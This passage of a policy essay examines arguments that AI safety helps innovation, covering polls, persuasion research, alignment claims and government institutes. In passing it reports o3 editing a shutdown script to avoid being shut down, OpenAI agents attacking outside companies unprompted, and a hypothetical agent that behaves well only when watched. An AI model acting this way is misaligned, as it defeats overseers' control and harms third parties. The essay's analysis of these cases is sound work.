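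Sponsors and wording can't easily explain the whole pattern, though. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a different method, asking people in seven countries to choose between invented policies whose features varied at random, including whether they put safety or innovation first. This design measures how much one feature affects people's choices when the others change too. In all three areas of application the study tested, people on average preferred policies that put safety first. In China the result pointed the same way but was not statistically significant (p = 0.072).

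### Does the public need an innovation argument?

When four out of five people already choose safety over innovation, a message that the two are compatible can win over at most the remaining fifth. But this support may be less firm than polls suggest, because respondents hear only one or two sentences of opposing argument and give up nothing by choosing safety.

The Program for Public Consultation's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) presented the opposing arguments more fully. The University of Maryland group gave 1,202 adults a briefing and arguments for and against each proposal, all of which experts from both sides had checked. One proposal would require AI programs to pass a government test before anyone used them for decisions in areas such as health care, banking and hiring. Between 59% and 69% of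 respondents found the opposing arguments convincing, including one that too much caution "will hurt innovation". Between 77% and 84% found the supporting arguments convincing, and 79% backed the test in the end.

People can therefore take the worry about innovation seriously and still support a safety measure. An advocate who speaks to the public may only have to explain why the measure is worth some delay, without proving that safety speeds up innovation. However, the test in that survey was partly about discrimination and security, and people might judge a test for loss of control differently.

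National advantage seems to matter more to voters than innovation. When the AI Policy Institute asked voters for their top goal in AI policy, 71% chose keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and maintaining the country's strategic advantage, while 17% chose giving developers the freedom to innovate. In the Gallup poll, 79% thought it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries, but 80% also wanted to keep the safety rules.

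Swartz (2026), in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*, reports that a majority of 2,702 registered voters wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead. But thinking about competition with China can change opinion. In a poll by America's New Majority Project, the share who wanted AI developed as quickly as possible rose 14 points to 33% after respondents considered the threat of China leading the world. This supports the objection that advocates who talk about winning may strengthen the case for speed.

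A larger problem is that the public pays little attention to AI. Trippenbach and colleagues cite a five-country survey in which people ranked AI as a lesser problem than war, climate change and unemployment. Politicians can safely ignore even a large majority if its members don't base their votes on the issue. Arguing that safety is good for innovation seems unlikely to change that, since the people who care most about innovation tend to worry least about AI.

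### Evidence from other causes

People who promote social causes inside companies also tend to think that appealing to profit works best. Mayer, Ashford and colleagues (2019), in *The money or the morals?*, tested this for issues such as protecting the environment and curbing poverty, and found that moral language influenced managers more than economic language, especially when it fitted the company's values. In an earlier summary of five studies, Mayer (2016), in *Ethics By Design*, reported that the business case had no effect.

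The research combined surveys with an experiment. In one survey of more than 400 American employees, about half had at some point urged their employer to take a stand, according to the trade publication CleanLink. The researchers then compared the arguments employees had used with what their managers did. Employees who choose moral language may differ in other ways, for example by caring more or having more sympathetic managers, so the surveys alone can't show that the language itself influenced managers. The researchers think moral arguments work by making managers anticipate guilt, according to the University of Michigan's *Fostering social change at work takes more than money*.

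If an AI company has promised to build AI safely, an engineer who wants it to test for hidden behaviour might therefore do better to remind her manager of that promise than to invent a financial benefit. This approach is less suited to persuading an outside investor who has made no such promise. Other research has also found that moral language can deepen divisions between people who disagree.

A business case can also put off people who already support the cause. In five experiments with 151 to 1,019 participants each, Georgeac and Rattan (2022), in *The business case for diversity backfires*, compared companies that justified diversity by its benefits to performance with companies that called it fair. LGBTQ+ professionals, women in science and engineering, and African American students all expected to belong less at a company that made the business case. The experiment with women found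 no such effect among men.

The Smith School of Business' *The problem with how we talk about diversity* reports that in one of the experiments, with 480 African American students, the fairness case also lowered participants' sense of belonging, though by less. So a moral justification isn't always harmless either. By analogy, safety researchers might avoid a company that says it values their work only because it sells. But the participants feared that a company would judge them by their social group, which isn't the concern for safety researchers. They were also reacting to short statements from employers rather than to real jobs.

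The best support for tailoring messages comes from research on moral reframing, or arguing for a policy in terms of the audience's values. In *From Gulf to Bridge*, Feinberg and Willer (2015) asked 93 liberals to write arguments that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, with the chance of a $50 bonus for success. Only 9% appealed to values that conservatives hold more strongly, such as loyalty, while 74% appealed to liberal values and 34% contradicted conservative ones. In four further experiments, arguments that fitted the audience's values were typically more persuasive.

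Advocates who write about extinction for venture capitalists may be making the same mistake as those 93 liberals. But the experiments concerned moral values, and profit is not a moral value, so they support Crawford, who told believers in progress that safety is part of progress, more than Ralston, who told investors that safety could earn returns.

The effect is also unreliable. Feinberg and Willer cite earlier studies by other researchers in which reframing worked only on conservatives, and not in every study. They suspect that those messages, a single sentence each, were too short. More recent research casts doubt on tailoring in general. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) describes a study in which highly customised political messages written by AI programs persuaded people no better than one basic argument.

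The closest equivalent of the innovation pitch is climate campaigners' promotion of co-benefits, such as new jobs and cleaner air. In 2016 Paul Bain and colleagues reported that people in 24 countries who expected such benefits were more motivated to act on climate change. This was a correlation, and people who already want action may be more inclined to believe in its benefits. The same year, Thomas Bernauer and Liam McGrath tested such messages in experiments with Americans and found that simply reframing climate policy around co-benefits was unlikely to raise support for it.

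### What a direct test would take

An experiment on founders would need far more people than the existing studies of technical and investor audiences. Suppose half of founders would support testing before release after reading a neutral text, and a researcher wants to know whether the innovation argument raises this to 60%. By the usual standards, she accepts a 5% chance of seeing an effect that isn't there and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real one. The number of founders she needs in each group is then roughly

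7.84 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 384.

A third group that reads a plain warning would bring the total to about 1,150 founders. If the argument raised support by only five points, she would need about 1,560 in each group. The pilot study of machine-learning researchers had 28 participants in all, and the investor survey had 56.

She would also need to ask about more than the defences customers want, because the innovation argument is most believable for those and would probably do well. She could add a measure that delays a product and brings in no customers, such as a search for hidden behaviour, and ask again some months later. The answers would show whether founders had come to support safety in general or only the measures that help them sell.

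## Where does the argument misstate what the field claims?

People who hear that safety helps innovation may take this as a summary of what AI safety researchers believe. Five common versions of the argument misrepresent those beliefs. Advocates who use them seldom say anything plainly false, and several correct the mistake elsewhere in the same article, where a busy reader may miss it.

### Reliability in place of alignment

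*AI Is Teaching Itself Survival Instincts In Order To Escape Human Control* (Rosenblatt, 2025), a Wall Street Journal commentary, calls RLHF "the alignment breakthrough that catalyzed today's AI boom" and compares an AI model without it to a brilliant employee who ignores instructions. This account is mostly about reliability. But according to CNAS (2026), misalignment, in which a system learns to pursue something other than the intended objective, "adds challenges beyond issues with more general unreliability".

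A system could please every customer and still be misaligned. Suppose a company trains an agent to manage its clients' computer networks by rewarding the jobs that people approve of. One agent could earn the reward by pursuing the client's goals, and another by pursuing something else, such as more computing power, while doing good work whenever someone might check. Both would behave identically in every job that anyone rates, so the ratings couldn't favour either one. They would behave differently only when nobody is looking, so customer reviews wouldn't reveal the difference.

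Ordinary checks are good at catching faults that occur at random. If an agent fails at one job in 1,000 at random, an auditor who inspects 10,000 jobs should find about ten failures, with less than a one in 20,000 chance of finding none. But if the agent misbehaves only in jobs that it correctly expects nobody to inspect, she will find no misbehavior, however many jobs she inspects.

Rosenblatt acknowledged the difference in the same article, writing that models behave "as though they're aligned without actually being aligned". His main example was a test by the non-profit Palisade Research, in which OpenAI's o3 model edited a script to prevent its own shutdown in 79 of 100 trials. It still edited the script 7% of the time when told to allow the shutdown. Rosenblatt concluded that the model had worked out that staying on served its other goals. Palisade gave a more modest explanation, that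 training on mathematics and coding problems may teach a model to get around obstacles to success.

A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax*, an essay by AE Studio, criticised RLHF more harshly. The reader argued that RLHF trains a model to avoid actions that people can recognise as bad, so the model will look aligned almost by definition, and people may stop working on the real problem. AE Studio replied that it had never called RLHF a solution, and that models trained this way at least do not, by default, tell anyone who asks how to make anthrax.

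The best defence of this pitch is that reliability and alignment overlap. Another reader of the essay observed that an AI which ignores all your instructions is neither useful nor aligned. Logs and monitoring tools that a customer demands for commercial reasons can also help catch an agent that disobeys. An advocate can therefore fairly tell a founder that making a product reliable solves part of the problem, as long as she adds that other parts remain.

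### "No trade-off" in place of "often none, sometimes a severe one"

Ralston ended his essay for investors by writing that "safety and security don't need to be at odds with profit and progress". Two New York legislators made a similar promise in September 2025, when they praised California's new AI safety law as "pro-safety and pro-innovation" and urged their own state to adopt one like it (Gounardes and Bores, *Sen. Gounardes and AM Bores*, 2025).

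A year later, the same two legislators joined three others in asking AI companies to slow down together. In *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (Gounardes, Bores and colleagues, 2026), they called coordinated pacing "likely the only" way to prevent a catastrophe. They wanted it to last until safety progress had demonstrably overtaken the race to build more capable systems.

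This was not a contradiction, because the New York bill required the largest developers to have safety plans for severe risks, and such plans need not delay anything. The evidence had also changed. In the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, OpenAI's agents had hacked a second company, Modal Labs. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said this had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But anyone who thought "pro-safety and pro-innovation" described everything AI safety advocates might want would have been surprised.

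Some proposals go much further than a pause at one company. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) calls for a worldwide halt before anyone trains a dangerous system, and for limits on some AI research. It warns that even a five-year pause might be too short. Someone who has heard only that there is no trade-off between safety and innovation would not know that serious people in the field propose this.

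AE Studio's essay is more careful than the slogan. It says that a negative alignment tax "doesn't eliminate all tradeoffs between performance and alignment", because a better method improves the options but developers must still choose between them. Suppose a developer can build a model that scores 80 for performance and 60 for safety, or one that scores 60 and 80. A new alignment method adds 10 points to every score, so the options become 90 and 70, or 70 and 90. Both are better than before, but the safer model still scores 20 points lower on performance.

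One reader of the essay pointed out that people use "alignment tax" for at least three different things:

- how much harder it is to build the easiest safe version of a transformative AI than the easiest dangerous one
- how much harder it is to build the transformative AI that people are likely to build if it also has to be safe
- how much the average effort on alignment takes away from an AI's usefulness.

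AE Studio's examples mainly concern the average effect on usefulness. AE Studio accepted that an average gain in usefulness does not necessarily make safe AI easier to build than dangerous AI. It said it was interested in methods so useful that even a developer indifferent to safety would have to adopt them.

In Ralston's defence, he claims only that safety and profit "don't need to be at odds", meaning that they can go together. Many of his readers wrongly assume that all safety work slows progress, and he is right to correct them. But people who oppose a slowdown can use the same slogan. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation called his response to the warnings of September 2026 "The Case for Safer AI Without Slowing Progress". An advocate who had spent years promising safer AI without a slowdown would find it awkward to explain why she now wanted one.

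### Evidence from today's models in place of an answer about later ones

Around the time President Trump returned to office, Rosenblatt argued in *How Trump can make AI safe*, published in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, that "the best alignment research enhances capabilities". In the Wall Street Journal he went further and promised that a country that learned to maintain alignment would have AI with "superhuman capability" that fought for the country's interests. But his main evidence was RLHF, which made models useful while people could still judge most of their answers.

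In a note to the clean-energy version of its 2025 essay, AE Studio conceded that such methods are "highly unlikely to be sufficient for aligning superintelligent systems". It added that making models more capable can create new problems by giving them more ways to get around human oversight. This is a large concession to put in a note, and the version for conservatives omits it.

The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* (2024) explains why success with present models might not last. Reviewers reward the answers they like, which works fairly well while the model is less perceptive than they are. But an AI that could do a decade of military research in a few months would be smarter than its reviewers, and might learn to pretend to accept their guidance.

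Researchers could try to inspect such a model's internal workings instead of relying on its answers, but they disagree about whether this will work. When CaML, a group that studies how to make AI systems compassionate, surveyed users of the Effective Altruism Forum, 84% expected deceptive AIs to be able to hide unwanted behaviour from this kind of inspection. A panel of 14 researchers was close to evenly split. Neither group is representative, because the forum attracts people who worry about AI and about half the panel worked mainly on animal welfare, digital minds or extreme suffering.

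One reader of AE Studio's 2025 essay wrote that its argument relied on nobody soon building an unaligned superintelligence with current methods, and that the company should defend this assumption openly. AE Studio replied that it hoped there would be enough time but did not know. Another reader worried that people in the field were not telling the public clearly enough that they had no solution.

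The best argument for relying on today's evidence is that no other evidence exists. Someone who predicts that present methods will fail on superintelligent systems is also guessing about machines that nobody has tested. A reader of *The case for a negative alignment tax* argued, more optimistically, that models may learn human values more easily than they learn to act competently in the world, because people have written so much about what they value. If so, alignment might keep up with capability. But a model can know what people value without pursuing it, so evidence that models understand human values is not enough to establish the theory.

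### Trust in place of whether trust is deserved

Ralston also wrote that "safety enables trust, which is a prerequisite for progress". Investors are beginning to see trustworthy AI as "a material business factor", according to the OECD's *Investors matter for the future of trustworthy AI. Are they ready?* In the Newsweek article *Trust Is the Missing Ingredient in the AI Revolution*, Leibner warned that a "trust deficit" could turn a historic opportunity into resistance and wasted investment.

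AI safety researchers mostly ask whether a system deserves trust. A company can make people trust its AI more by advertising it, without changing the AI. It can also lose trust while making its AI safer, if it finds a hidden fault and tells the public, so a company that wants trust above all has a reason not to look for faults.

Greater trust can even increase total harm, if adoption grows faster than risk falls. *AI adoption should not outpace our ability to control it* (Torreggiani, Rogers and Chowdhury, 2026) argues that competition is already pushing AI into use too quickly. Suppose 1,000 companies use a system, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of a serious accident. On average, there will be one accident every ten years. If developers then halve the risk, and this increases trust so much that 20,000 companies use the system, there will be about one accident every year, ten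 times as many as before.

Twenty times as many companies also benefit, so this could be worthwhile if the accidents are ordinary, but it would be terrible if a single accident could permanently damage the whole world.

However, many people who talk about trust mean deserved trust. Ralston's example was aviation, which had earned its passengers' confidence. Leibner wrote that trust is a judgement about someone's sincerity, reliability, competence and caring, not blind faith, and that trust in one area does not automatically carry over to another. By that standard, trusting a chatbot to write good emails is not enough reason to trust it to run a power station.

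The Council on Foreign Relations' *Building Trust in AI Is Critical to the Frontier's Future* (2026) shows how to make this pitch without misleading anyone. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the US National Security Agency, noted that AI companies have often paid the organisations that review them, and have hired away the reviewers' staff. He proposed that a separate non-profit should fund the reviewers with the companies' money, and that Congress should authorise a body to certify the reviewers and enforce standards. Nguyen also reported that executives saw such assurances as a competitive advantage for American AI. That gives investors a commercial reason to support his plan, but its purpose is to find out whether AI deserves trust.

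### Victory in place of shared danger

Rosenblatt wrote in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, "By solving alignment first, America can achieve lasting technological dominance." *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues instead that "any actor building ASI [artificial superintelligence], anywhere on earth, would threaten everyone". On this view, a country could solve alignment first and still be harmed if a rival built a superintelligence without solving it.

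The Center for AI Policy tried to combine the two ideas by calling safety "a required element of geopolitical power" and comparing misaligned AI to a missile that explodes on its launch pad. It concluded that it would not matter if China "beats" the United States to such a system. That follows if misaligned AI harms only the country that builds it. But the group also warned that misaligned AI is as likely to hurt its builders' opponents as its builders, in which case it would matter a great deal to Americans if China built it.

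Many people in the field think the race itself is part of the danger, for the reasons given in the racing models. Insiders told Mills that the race for supremacy may be incompatible with safety. According to the programmer Willison (2026), the employees who signed the *Pacing the Frontier* letter in July 2026 were worried about intense competitive pressure as AI companies automate their own research. An official who had heard only the argument about dominance could reasonably think these people wanted to help one side go faster.

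The AI Now Institute, a critic of the large AI companies, argues that once people think of AI as an arms race, any restraint on those companies looks "plainly unpatriotic".

Rosenblatt had a good answer to part of this. In the same sentence as his promise of dominance, he rejected "merely winning a preliminary sprint toward an uncontrollable technology". He also urged Trump to negotiate a framework for responsible development and to avoid pushing China into treating AI as a contest that only one country can win. He was writing for people who already wanted to win, and he tried to persuade them that winning with an AI they couldn't control would be pointless. The Center for AI Policy used its missile example to argue for compulsory outside testing, which could slow American companies down.

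But Rosenblatt also wanted a Manhattan Project that would prioritise both capabilities and alignment. People who think faster progress is the main danger would object to prioritising capabilities.

### What does the field claim?

These corrections are complicated by the fact that AI safety researchers disagree with one another. The most useful evidence about their views on innovation comes from AE Studio's own *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024), which reports the answers of about 125 alignment researchers. The company later described them as more than 100 grant-funded researchers.

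| Statement | Response |
|---|---|
| Researchers should not do alignment research that might also advance capabilities | About 70% disagreed |
| Advancing capabilities and doing alignment research are mutually exclusive goals | About 65% disagreed |
| "I currently support pausing or dramatically slowing AI development" | More than 60% agreed |

Of the respondents, 65% rejected the idea that safety and capability work exclude each other, and 60% wanted to pause or dramatically slow AI development, so at least a quarter held both views. Respondents also generally thought that alignment research was not on track to solve the problem. An advocate who quotes only the 65% reports a real result but leaves out the answers an innovation-minded audience would most want to know about.

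The answers show that these researchers considered alignment and capabilities research compatible, but they don't show that the researchers expected alignment to improve products. Berg and colleagues suggested that respondents were relaxed about the overlap because capabilities were advancing so quickly that alignment research was unlikely to add much to that progress. That explanation would give investors little reason to believe that alignment is profitable.

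AE Studio recruited nearly all the respondents by posting on LessWrong, a forum where people have long discussed the dangers of AI, and offered to give $40 to charity for each eligible respondent. Most respondents were under 30, and only four called themselves conservative. They included staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and 18% said they led or helped to lead an alignment organisation. However, this method would have missed many academics and government testers who work on safety but don't read the forum. The survey is also from April 2024, long before AI agents began attacking outside companies.

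The respondents also greatly overestimated how hostile their colleagues were to capability work. Even someone inside the field can therefore misreport its views without meaning to.

Estimates of the danger vary just as much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) cites a 2023 survey in which AI researchers put the average risk of extinction within 100 years at 14.4%, with individual answers from almost zero to near certainty. An average like that is a poor guide to what a typical researcher thinks, since nine people answering 5% and one answering 99% would also average 14.4%. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) suggests surveying American and Chinese experts about the risks and the best ways to address them, but predicts contradictory answers and no clear majority.

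A pitch can therefore accurately represent one camp's view. Some researchers believe the best hope is to find alignment methods so useful that every company will adopt them, and they can fairly say so to a venture capitalist. They mislead the investor only if they imply that the whole field agrees. A short qualification avoids this, such as "I think we can make safety profitable, though many of my colleagues want to slow down."

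### The opposite error

An advocate who talks only about extinction also misrepresents the field. The researchers in AE Studio's survey were most enthusiastic about testing models and studying how they work internally, and much of that work deals with faults in present systems. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* was about accidents such as a robot knocking things over. A founder who hears only about extinction might reasonably conclude that AI safety can't help a company stop its agent from deleting files.

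This kind of pitch also makes support for safety work depend on the most disputed claim, that AI could cause extinction. The Center for Data Innovation compares predictions of extinction with earlier fears that tiny self-replicating machines would consume the world or that the Large Hadron Collider would create a black hole that swallowed it. A listener who finds that comparison convincing and has heard no other argument for safety work has no reason to support it. Castro had another reason, because he knew that agents had already found ways around their restrictions.

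The computer scientist Andrew Ng wanted to drop the term "AI safety". In *The Difference Between “AI Safety” and “Responsible AI”* (Ng, 2025), he argued that AI, like a laptop, is neither safe nor unsafe, and that harm depends on how people use it. He thought the Bletchley summit had slowed European AI development by wasting time on "science-fiction AI fears".

Ng's laptop comparison doesn't cover everything the field studies, though he has a point about people who discuss only distant dangers. He accepted that the way an aeroplane is built can make it unsafe even with a skilled and attentive pilot. During an internal test, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to, which looks much more like a faulty aircraft than a misused laptop. An advocate could use the incident to explain to someone like Ng why misalignment is an engineering problem, without first asking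 him to believe that AI could cause extinction.

### A pitch without the distortions

*Pacing the Frontier* shows that an appealing message can include an unwelcome request. It opens by saying that AI could help to create "a dramatically better future" but that this is not guaranteed, a passage the blogger thezvi quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. It then asks for tools to slow down. Both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. However, the signatories already knew the subject well, and the letter asked for the ability to slow down rather than an immediate slowdown.

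Suppose an advocate has been telling officials: "Aligned AI is better AI. There is no trade-off between safety and progress, the public will trust AI once it is safe, and the country that solves alignment first will win." She wants money for alignment research and a law that requires outside testing. She could say this instead:

> "AI could cure diseases and make this country richer, and I want it to do both. Some alignment research will help with that directly, because an agent that follows instructions is a better product. Other research may never pay for itself, such as looking for things a model does only when nothing suggests it is being checked. I am asking you to fund both kinds, because the methods that work on today's models probably won't be enough for much more capable ones, and nobody knows yet what will be. I also want independent testers who can stop a release and who publish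 what they find, including the bad news. That will give people a good reason to trust the systems that pass. Usually the tests will be a very small burden on a company, but sometimes they could delay it by months. Many of my colleagues think the whole industry should slow down, and others disagree. I would like us to lead the world in this work and China to copy it, because an AI that nobody can control would endanger us whoever built it."

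In the new version, the advocate still offers better products, public trust and national leadership. It takes about a minute and a half to say, up from about 15 seconds. If she has only 15 seconds, she could tell the official, "A lot of safety work will make AI better, but some of it will mean waiting. I'm asking you to support both."

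## What happened when safety and the goal it was sold on came apart?

Critics of promoting AI safety as good for innovation predict that people who support it for that reason will stop when innovation seems to need something else. Governments and companies have revised enough policies since 2023 to check this prediction. Their official documents show how they justified safety before and after the revisions, and their budgets, staffing and published tests show whether anything other than the wording changed.

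### Four summits

From the start, governments argued for AI safety both as protection from danger and as a way to gain AI's benefits. In November 2023, 28 countries and the EU agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). They warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" through misuse or problems of control. They also asked countries to consider a "pro-innovation and proportionate" approach to regulation. In *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023), the British hosts described the agreement as an effort to unlock the benefits of AI "by ensuring it remains safe".

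Innovation became an official theme at the next summit, in May 2024. In *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (Australian Department of Industry, 2024), ten countries and the EU called safety, innovation and inclusivity "interrelated goals". In an annex, they presented safety as a means to innovation, describing it as "a key element in furtherance of responsible AI innovation".

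This did not yet displace concern about dangerous AI. A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU recognised that a model might evade human oversight by deceiving people or copying itself without permission. They planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks would become severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in Paris.

The French hosts called their February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit. Shortly before it began, Transformer published a draft of the closing statement in *Leaked* and complained that it "barely mentions AI risks". The final statement contained no thresholds, though its signatories affirmed that the benefits of AI depend on trust and safety. According to Business Standard, 58 countries, the EU and the African Union signed, but the United States and Britain refused.

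Those two governments seem to have had quite different objections. US Vice President Vance told the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety" (quoted in *The Digital Gorilla*, Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026). A British government spokesperson said the statement did not deal well enough with national security.

Both countries then endorsed the *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026), along with China and 84 others. The declaration does not contain the words "safety" or "risk", whereas "risk" appears more than a dozen times in the Bletchley text.

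| Summit | Gravest danger in the text | Link between safety and benefit | Countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, 2023 | Catastrophic harm, from misuse or problems of control | AI has to be safe to fulfil its potential | 28 |
| Seoul, 2024 | Help with weapons, or models that evade oversight | Safety is a key element of responsible innovation | 10 leaders, 27 ministers |
| Paris, 2025 | Damage to the integrity of information | The benefits depend on trust and safety | 58 |
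| New Delhi, 2026 | None | Secure and trustworthy AI builds trust and increases benefits | 87 |

Governments linked safety to benefit in all four texts, but they wrote less about the danger over time and eventually left it out. Critics of the instrumental pitch would expect this. In the New Delhi text, governments described trustworthy AI as good for the economy without explaining what harm people feared.

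However, the hosts had also changed. Araujo, Fort and Guest had already noted in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) that France put more weight on innovation, and that people in India were thinking mainly about health, education and agriculture. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reports that India deliberately widened the agenda to economic growth and inclusion. India's summit was also the first in the series held in the Global South, according to Nolan's *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026). The number of countries may matter too, since it is harder to get 87 countries to agree on alarming language than it is to get 28 to agree.

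The summits are therefore an awkward test, because the governments at Bletchley had stated the danger plainly and that did not keep it on the agenda either. But the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of that summit, still covered loss of control in its 2026 edition.

### Britain: a new name and more money

Britain justified its AI policy as good for innovation before it had a safety institute. In March 2023 the Conservative government published a white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, which proposed no new law and left AI to existing regulators. In November it set up the AI Safety Institute. That month a minister told Parliament that to seize the benefits of AI "we must tackle the risks" (Parallel Parliament, *Thursday 9th November 2023*, 2023).

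After Labour won the 2024 election, the new technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit. The press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (UK government, 2025), promised that the institute would raise public confidence in AI and speed up adoption, so that "we can unleash the economic growth that will put more money in people's pockets". It also announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore uses of AI in public services.

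Kyle made much the same argument as the Conservatives had, but said more about money. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, he rejected "the doomsayers and the pessimists" and promised jobs and growth, then added that none of it would be possible without reducing the risks.

The institute would no longer work on bias or freedom of speech, and it gained a team on criminal misuse. Yet Kyle said in the press release that its work "won't change", and he told Parliament that the new name reflected what had always been the team's priorities (Parallel Parliament's *Monday 24th February 2025*). Kyle's statements can both be true only if bias had never been a large part of the institute's work.

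Kyle also continued to discuss the risks that matter most to AI safety researchers. He wrote to the chair of the Commons science committee that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, and that the country must not ignore this (Kyle, 2025).

The institute's later work supports his view. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research. It has since tested whether models sabotage safety research, and it published a frank account of the July 2026 exercise in which agents attacked strangers. The AI Security Institute now describes its mission as giving governments "a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". In its policy entry *AI Security Institute* (2026), the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) even describes the mandate as broader than before, because it covers both safety and security.

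Its budget grew too. In 2024 Araujo and colleagues put its funding at about £100 million until 2030, enough for dozens of researchers. In October 2026 the finance ministry announced another £120 million in *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (HM Treasury, 2026), twice what the same package added to a fund that invests in British AI companies. The ministry justified the money on economic grounds, saying that the opportunities of AI "will only be realised" if businesses and public services can withstand new threats, and that managing those threats gives investors the confidence to build in Britain.

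British ministers justified the institute by growth for three years and ended up giving it more money, the opposite of what the prediction implies. But the institute had never hindered growth much. Araujo and colleagues point out that none of the early safety institutes, in Britain, the United States and Japan, had regulatory powers. Companies let the British institute test their models by agreement, and it cannot stop a release. Support for the institute therefore did not have to survive a conflict between growth and safety. A bill that let the institute block a British company's launch would be a much harder test of that support.

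The government has since moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, the department that supports the prime minister. According to the *Machinery of government changes fact sheet* (UK government), a new AI Taskforce at the centre of government will pursue the opportunities AI holds "for growth, prosperity and public sector transformation". The move could give the testers more influence over the prime minister, or it could put them closer to people whose job is to speed up adoption.

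So far there is some evidence of influence. On 30 November 2026 the prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a parliamentary committee that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The AI Security Institute published a letter to Burnham from its directors the same day (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). The institute warned that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems (The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). Burnham wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027.

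Testers funded for the sake of growth may have given a prime minister a new reason to care about safety. But Burnham also told the committee that AI appeared to have assisted a cyberattack on the work and pensions ministry the week before, which would have worried a prime minister even without the letter.

### The United States: a new mission

The Biden administration promoted its AI safety institute partly as good for innovation. In November 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, argued that safety builds trust, trust speeds up adoption, and adoption leads to more innovation. The institute had $10 million and about a dozen staff, according to Araujo and colleagues.

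In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Raimondo's successor under President Trump, turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" and promised that "innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit companies, and those that took part in its tests did so voluntarily.

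The centre's list of tasks shows what the mission kept, gained and lost:

- It kept voluntary agreements with developers and tests for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also stayed within NIST, the government's standards agency.
- It gained the job of comparing American AI with that of rivals and tracking who adopts foreign systems. It also had to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad, and to help ensure that the United States dominates international standards.
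- It lost the word "safety" from its name, and no task mentions loss of control.

Lutnick told the centre to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", but AI safety researchers want to study loss of control before anyone can demonstrate it on a large scale. The centre looks for "covert, malicious behavior", but its instructions mention this only for adversaries' systems. The same methods would work on an American model that hid its behaviour from its developer, and the centre's wider mission includes finding threats in American systems. Still, an official deciding how to use a dozen staff would see from the instructions that adversaries' models come first.

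Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Washington AI Network's *Commerce Secretary Lutnick Announces New Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) described Trump as closing the old institute. Carvao (2025) thought the emphasis had moved from safety to "secure innovation". According to MacKenzie's *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". That praise may have been partly tactical, since a group that wants officials to keep testing models has good reason to congratulate them for it.

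The centre continued testing. In September 2025 it reported that agents built on models from the Chinese company DeepSeek were much easier to hijack than agents built on leading American models. This was real safety work, because a hijacked agent can hurt people whoever made it. It also suited a government that wanted customers to choose American AI. Lutnick's statement gave no budget or staff numbers, so we can't tell from it whether the centre got more people for the extra tasks or had to take time from its old ones.

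The American case fits the prediction better than the British one. Officials had presented the institute as helping innovation. New officials then decided that innovation needed fewer restraints, and the institute's mission changed accordingly. Even so, the most obviously useful testing continued.

Both governments were responding to criticism made before the institutes were renamed. Araujo and colleagues reported in 2024 that some analysts thought the institutes neglected national competitiveness and innovation, while others thought they neglected fairness and bias. Both governments gave more weight to competitiveness and innovation, and Britain said its institute would not focus on fairness and bias.

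### The European Union: from advantage to burden

The EU is the clearest test, because its experts promised in 2019 that trustworthy AI would be a competitive advantage. Lawmakers then passed the AI Act in 2024, which sets binding rules for "high-risk" uses, such as hiring, lending and policing, and separate rules for companies that develop general-purpose models.

Opinion in Brussels was already shifting. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, warned in a report for the European Commission that heavy regulation was holding back Europe's technology companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. Among other things, it would postpone the rules for high-risk uses of AI from August 2026 to as late as December 2027. The Commission presented the package as a way to make European companies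 more competitive.

Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues report that Merve Hickok, president of the advocacy group Center for AI and Digital Policy, said the proposal would "let loose unsafe AI systems in the EU".

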